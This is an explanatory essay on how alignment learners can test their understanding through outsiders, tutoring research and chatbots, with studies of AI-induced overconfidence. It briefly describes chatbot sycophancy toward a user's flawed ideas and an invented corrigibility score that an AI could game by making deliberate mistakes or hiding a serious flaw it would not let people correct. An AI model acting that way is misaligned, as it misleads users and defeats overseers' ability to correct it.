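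The researchers designed the four paths to illustrate the distinction, so these are easy cases. The definition also becomes impractical to calculate in large environments. And a learner who correctly predicts that some definition will count a river as an agent has shown that she understands the definition, but she still has to decide whether it is a good one.

Finally, she can predict what an expert will object to. In his comment on Wentworth's principles, Shimi guessed three of Wentworth's replies. He expected Wentworth to agree that learning human values was one of the hard problems people avoid, and Wentworth did, though he called it more debatable. He expected some disagreement about whether a right operationalization always exists, and got it. He also expected Wentworth to reject starting with theorems about a system's behavior, but Wentworth said this was fine as long as people didn't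 stop there. The wrong guess was probably the most useful, because it showed Shimi that he had misunderstood where they disagreed.

Predicting an expert's objection works for any topic, but it is the weakest of the substitutes. A learner may predict the objection because she knows the expert's habits, without understanding why it matters. The expert may also be wrong. Her mentor can ask her to write down the reasoning behind the objection too. He should write his own objection before he reads hers, or he may decide that her answer was what he had in mind.

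## Does explaining the idea to an outsider, or to a chatbot, reveal the gaps?

An expert usually makes sense of an argument before objecting to it, and may fix problems in it without noticing. People outside the field can't make those fixes, so a mentor can also ask a learner to explain her idea to someone who has never read anything about alignment.

Suppose a learner tells a member of her reading group, "A chatbot isn't an agent, but it becomes one when you run it in a loop with tools." (Tools are programs the model can use, such as a web browser.) He replies, "Right, because then it can pursue a goal over many steps." But her sentence didn't mention goals or steps. He supplied them from his own idea of an agent, and she may well remember the improved version as hers.

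She then says the same sentence to her aunt, who runs a bakery. Her aunt asks what the loop does. The learner explains that the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the model sees the result before it picks the next action. Her aunt says this sounds like last Sunday, when a chatbot gave her a bread recipe, she told it the dough was too wet, and it told her what to do next. Her example raises the question of whether the chatbot was an agent.

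If the learner says yes, she has to give up the first half of her sentence, since people use chatbots like this all the time. If she says no, she has to say what an agent needs besides the loop. She suggests that nobody should have to step in between actions. Her aunt replies that her oven already does this all night, checking its own temperature and turning the heat on and off.

Her aunt found both problems without knowing anything about agency. She had no technical meaning of "agent" to fill the gap with. Two members of a reading group may each have a technical meaning in mind and wrongly assume the other has the same one, as people do with ordinary nouns.

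The learner still needs her colleagues, because her aunt wouldn't have noticed if she had described a chatbot's training incorrectly. Many of an outsider's questions are also about background, such as what a model is. The learner can answer these quickly and write down only the questions that made her change her claim.

### What tutors learn from teaching

Researchers have studied the benefits of explaining things to others mostly in students who tutor other students. In their 2007 review of this research, *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi found that tutors can learn from tutoring, but that the gains are often underwhelming. To find out why, they examined what tutors do.

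Tutors can recite what they have read, which Roscoe and Chi call knowledge-telling, or they can rebuild it by connecting ideas and working out things that aren't in the text. For example, a tutor who recites might say that a corrigible system lets people correct it and shut it down, while one who rebuilds might stop halfway through that explanation and wonder whether the system also has to tell people that the shutdown button is broken. According to *Understanding Tutor Learning*, even trained tutors mostly recite.

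*Tutor learning*, a study of untrained tutors, found that they learned most when they monitored their own understanding, drew inferences to correct their misunderstandings, and went beyond the source material. Most of the time, they summarized the material instead. *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* considers the hypothesis that tutors recite because they don't check their own understanding well enough. If so, a false sense of clarity could prevent a learner from finding her gaps by explaining an idea to an outsider. A learner who feels that she understands agency has no reason to check, so she may recite the material without difficulty and never notice what she doesn't understand.

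The listener can interrupt this by asking questions. In *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring*, Roscoe and Chi analyzed what people said in tutoring sessions. Tutors introduced most of the topics, but their students got them to discuss those topics more thoroughly. The students' questions also influenced how tutors explained things and monitored their own understanding. The aunt's question about Sunday seems especially useful because the answer wasn't in anything the learner had read, so she couldn't recite it.

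*Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2024) combined 39 studies and found that people who taught the material learned more on average than people who only studied it. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. When people knew while studying that they would have to teach, the difference was 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile.

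An earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies, *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, estimated the benefit of preparing to teach at 0.35 and of preparing and then teaching at 0.56. More than half of the benefit therefore seems to come from preparing. *Learning by Teaching* (2023) separates preparing, explaining and interacting with the listener, and argues that each can help in a different way. A mentor can easily give a learner the benefit of preparing by telling her, before she starts reading, that she will have to explain the material to a relative.

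These averages don't show that having a listener helps, since students who explained material only to themselves gained about as much in the meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. The studies also measured how much people learned, not whether they stopped overrating their understanding. The case for explaining to an outsider therefore depends more on the research about questions, and on examples like the bakery, than on these averages.

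### When both people think it worked

Outsiders are often polite, so they may not point out the gaps in an explanation. Suppose the learner tells a friend that a corrigible AI is like a good new employee, who knows she will make mistakes and is glad when her manager corrects them. The friend has managed new employees, so he says this makes perfect sense.

A learner might explain corrigibility to an outsider by comparing the AI to a new employee who accepts correction. She thinks she has explained it and he thinks he has understood it, but he has mostly recalled what he already knew about employees. New employees accept correction because they want to get better at their jobs or keep them. The comparison makes a good story, so neither of them notices that it gives no reason why an AI would want either of those things.

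The learner can easily overestimate how much of her meaning got across. The closest recent evidence is *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, in which participants read about a woman who asks a chatbot when the canteen is open and then comments on its answer. When participants knew something the chatbot didn't that suggested she was being sarcastic, they more often expected the chatbot to take the comment as sarcasm, and even to apologize. The researchers call this an egocentric bias. A learner who knows what she means by "loop" could make the same mistake with her aunt, though the experiment didn't test conversations between people.

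Listeners can't reliably judge their own understanding either. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), people watched an explainer video and rated how well they understood the subject. Those who knew least overrated their understanding, while those who knew most slightly underrated theirs. Some of this pattern would appear anyway, because people who were unlucky on the knowledge test end up in the lowest group. But in the lower half, ratings had no significant correlation with knowledge. If the friend is in that half, the learner can conclude very little from hearing "that makes perfect sense."

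The same study suggests a remedy, since demanding tasks after the video appeared to help people judge their understanding. A mentor could similarly ask the friend listening to the learner to restate the idea without her words or her comparison. This is quick, and the friend will have trouble if the comparison was all he learned. But people can rephrase a sentence without understanding it.

Answers about a new case are harder to fake. Before the conversation, the learner writes down how a corrigible AI should behave when its user is about to make a correction that the AI considers a mistake: "It says so once, clearly, and then accepts the correction." After hearing her explanation, the friend answers the same question, "It should push back. That's what I want from good staff." His answer follows from her comparison, so the fault is in her explanation, which didn't cover how hard a corrigible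 AI may push or when arguing with its user becomes manipulation.

One wrong answer could be the listener's fault, but if a second person makes the same mistake, the problem is probably in the explanation. The mentor should also choose a case where common sense gives the wrong answer, or the friend may answer correctly without having learned anything. For example, an employee who hears that she will lose her job on Friday would sensibly start looking for another one, but a corrigible AI shouldn't prepare to keep running after people shut it down.

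### When an AI does the explaining

Many learners will ask a chatbot before they ask someone outside the field. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that researchers who rely on AI may come to believe they understand more than they do.

Messeri and Crockett start from people's tendency to mistake others' understanding for their own. They think AI makes this more likely because scientists hope it will be more objective and less limited than a human colleague, and so may trust it as a partner instead of using it as a tool. They cite experiments in which people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet for explanations or answering test questions with AI help.

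Messeri and Crockett describe two illusions besides the illusion of explanatory depth. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are only exploring those that AI tools can test. They may also believe that an AI has no point of view, when it has absorbed the views in its training data and those of its developers. Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to solve these problems, and think more convincing models could make the problems worse.

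A learner could have all three illusions after one question. Suppose she asks a chatbot for the main definitions of agency and gets four, each with a neat example. She can recite them, so she feels she understands them. She assumes there are only four, and she takes the list as a neutral summary of the field, though it may just reflect which definitions people have written about most.

Messeri and Crockett think the risks of using AI in research may be low for routine tasks and for work in a person's own field, such as code she could have written herself given enough time. Neither condition applies to a newcomer asking a chatbot about agency. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a commentary on the essay by Shiffrin and colleagues, argues that people need to think for themselves to detect illusions of understanding. Both papers are arguments, but researchers have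 since measured what happens when people learn with a chatbot.

### What the experiments measured

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people, most of them students in Europe, had six to eight minutes to use one of four versions of a chatbot to understand an academic concept. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question about the concept. A researcher graded the answers from 0 to 3.

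People with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on average and got a grade of 1.90. Those with a version designed around self-explanation rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and got a higher grade, 2.36. This is limited evidence that a chatbot makes people overconfident. The differences in grades on this task weren't statistically significant, and the self-ratings and grades use different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other. And because every group had a chatbot, the experiment can't show that people would have been less overconfident without one.

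The result was clearer on the second task, a coin-weighing puzzle graded from 0 to 4. People with the ordinary chatbot averaged 1.40, and people whose chatbot gave them hints did significantly better, by 1.14 standard deviations. This is good evidence for withholding answers, at least on puzzles.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to work with or without access to AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. Everyone then rated their knowledge from 0 to 10 and took a short test without any help.

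Students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. The students with AI had learned more, but they rated their knowledge almost the same as the students without it. This is the opposite of what Messeri and Crockett would lead us to expect. A week later, the students with AI still scored 3.9 points higher, but neither this difference (p = 0.068) nor the difference in self-ratings was statistically significant.

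Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this, rather than learning, accounts for roughly a fifth of the first gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

How students used the AI seems to have mattered. Most users worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and did better than the group without AI in both sessions. About 9% had it do the work for them. They handed in highly rated essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write without help. This comparison is weak evidence, because the students chose how to use the AI and 9% of them can only be a handful of people.

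Results from other studies are mixed on whether AI makes people overconfident. In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, medical students felt more confident with a chatbot but didn't perform significantly better. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students became more confident after using ChatGPT even though some of its advice was wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an experiment in which students who had practiced with unrestricted AI did worse in an exam without it and didn't realize they had.

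Other researchers found that people rated their own understanding fairly accurately, or even too low. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) asked 33 developers how well they understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with AI. Eighteen said they understood both equally well, twelve said they understood their own code better, and only three said they understood the AI's code better. Their ratings also seemed to match a measure of how well they understood the code. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of a statistics course, students with unrestricted access to AI tended to underrate themselves, while those without AI tended to overrate themselves.

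In a much larger experiment, researchers at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or AI-simplified versions (*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, 2025). People who read the simplified versions answered about 4% more questions correctly and rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. In this case, feeling that the text was clearer went along with understanding it slightly better.

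These results don't show that AI generally makes people overrate their understanding. The risk seems greater when people have the AI produce the answer than when they ask it to explain something, but none of these studies tested that directly. All of them also used tests with answers that someone could mark, so a student who misunderstands CRISPR after talking to a chatbot will get a question wrong and may find out why. Someone learning about corrigibility may never have to answer a question that reveals a misunderstanding.

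### The chatbot as a listener

Learners also explain their ideas to chatbots and ask for comments. A chatbot is a poor outsider because the vocabulary of alignment research appears many times in its training text. If the learner types in her sentence about loops and tools, she will probably get back three tidy paragraphs about goals, feedback and acting over many steps. The member of her reading group did the same thing less thoroughly. She may read the answer and believe it is exactly what she meant.

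Chatbots also produce text that fits a user's own ideas and history, according to *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper about delusions associated with AI use. The paper cites an argument that such text can feed confirmation bias. The same tendency could mislead a learner who is too pleased with an idea, even if she isn't delusional.

In an invented example, a learner suggests that an AI would stay corrigible if it tried to earn people's trust by accepting corrections. The chatbot calls the idea promising, names it "trust-based corrigibility", and writes a formula in which the AI's score is the number of corrections it accepts minus the number it refuses. By the end of the weekend, she has an abstract and a diagram, and believes she has found a new solution to the shutdown problem.

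But an AI that does its work perfectly gets no corrections, so it scores 0. An AI that makes ten harmless mistakes a day and accepts a correction for each scores 10. The formula therefore rewards an AI for making mistakes on purpose, much as an agent that values shutdown too highly has a reason to frighten people into shutting it down.

If the learner notices this, the chatbot can offer a repair, such as scoring the AI by the *proportion* of corrections it accepts. Now the AI gains nothing by making extra mistakes, because accepting one correction out of one is as good as accepting ten out of ten. But if it has a serious flaw that it wouldn't let people correct, it can keep a perfect score by hiding the flaw and accepting every correction to its spelling. Each repair can feel like progress because it fixes the last problem, and the learner may stop when she runs out of objections, even if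 the idea still doesn't work.

The baker could have found the first problem. If the learner had told her that the AI gets a point whenever it accepts a correction, she might have thought of paying her staff a bonus for every complaint they handled well, and asked whether they would start causing complaints to earn it. The formula and the name make that question harder to think of.

We don't know how often alignment newcomers mistake a chatbot's fluent text for a breakthrough. Carlsmith gives a good reason to expect they would have trouble noticing the mistake in his essay on automating alignment research. He distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. With a human colleague, we often have good evidence that she is trying to do good research and not just to please us. That evidence is harder to get for an AI, so we have to rely more on judging the text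 itself. In conceptual research, we can only do this by thinking and arguing about the text, which he considers a weak test.

One failure he discusses is sycophancy, in which an AI tells people what they want to hear. He imagines someone who asks an AI for help with a plan to build very capable AI and gets an answer that appeals to them because of flaws in their own view of the subject, and the plan then fails. The learner's formula may never fail in this way, because nobody is going to build an AI with it.

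Carlsmith was writing about AI systems that work at the level of top human experts. A beginner judging a chatbot's opinion of her own idea is probably in a worse position than the researchers he had in mind, because she knows less and wants the idea to be good.

### Asking a model to object

Chatbots can also be useful critics. Carlsmith has found them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions, and in 2025 he already considered them better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. The learner who asked a chatbot to develop her formula could instead have asked it how an AI might get a high score without being corrigible.

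Some evidence suggests that changing the chatbot's role helps. Hints worked better than the ordinary chatbot on the coin puzzle. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who were prompted to reflect accepted less of the wrong advice. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite research in which people got better at spotting flaws in reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions, but also evidence that questions alone may make people more engaged without teaching them more. None of these experiments involved agency or corrigibility.

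A model can object to anything, even a good idea, so the learner can't judge an idea just by counting objections. She could start two new conversations, present the idea as someone else's in both, and ask one model to show that it fails and the other to defend it. If both answers convince her, she has learned that she can't yet judge the idea. Having the models debate each other may not help her judge it. Carlsmith points out that a large team of average Mechanical Turk workers would be poorly placed to judge new work in string theory, even if they could listen to AIs debate it.

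A model can play the novice too, but it has already learned what "agent" means and tends to fill gaps that would stop a real outsider. The learner can limit this by telling it to ask one question at a time and never suggest better wording. She can also have it apply her definition literally. For example, she might define an agent as "anything that chooses its next action after seeing the result of its last one" and list an oven, a chess program and a river. She first sorts them into agents and non-agents herself, then asks the model to do the same using only her definition. Where the two lists differ, either her definition doesn't match what she meant or the model misapplied it, and she has to work out which.

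She should also check what she can explain without the model. Contractor and Reyes tested their students again after a week, with no AI and no notes. She can do the same by waiting a week and then writing her explanation from scratch. If a step is missing, she should try to work it out before she reopens the chat, to see whether she had only forgotten it.
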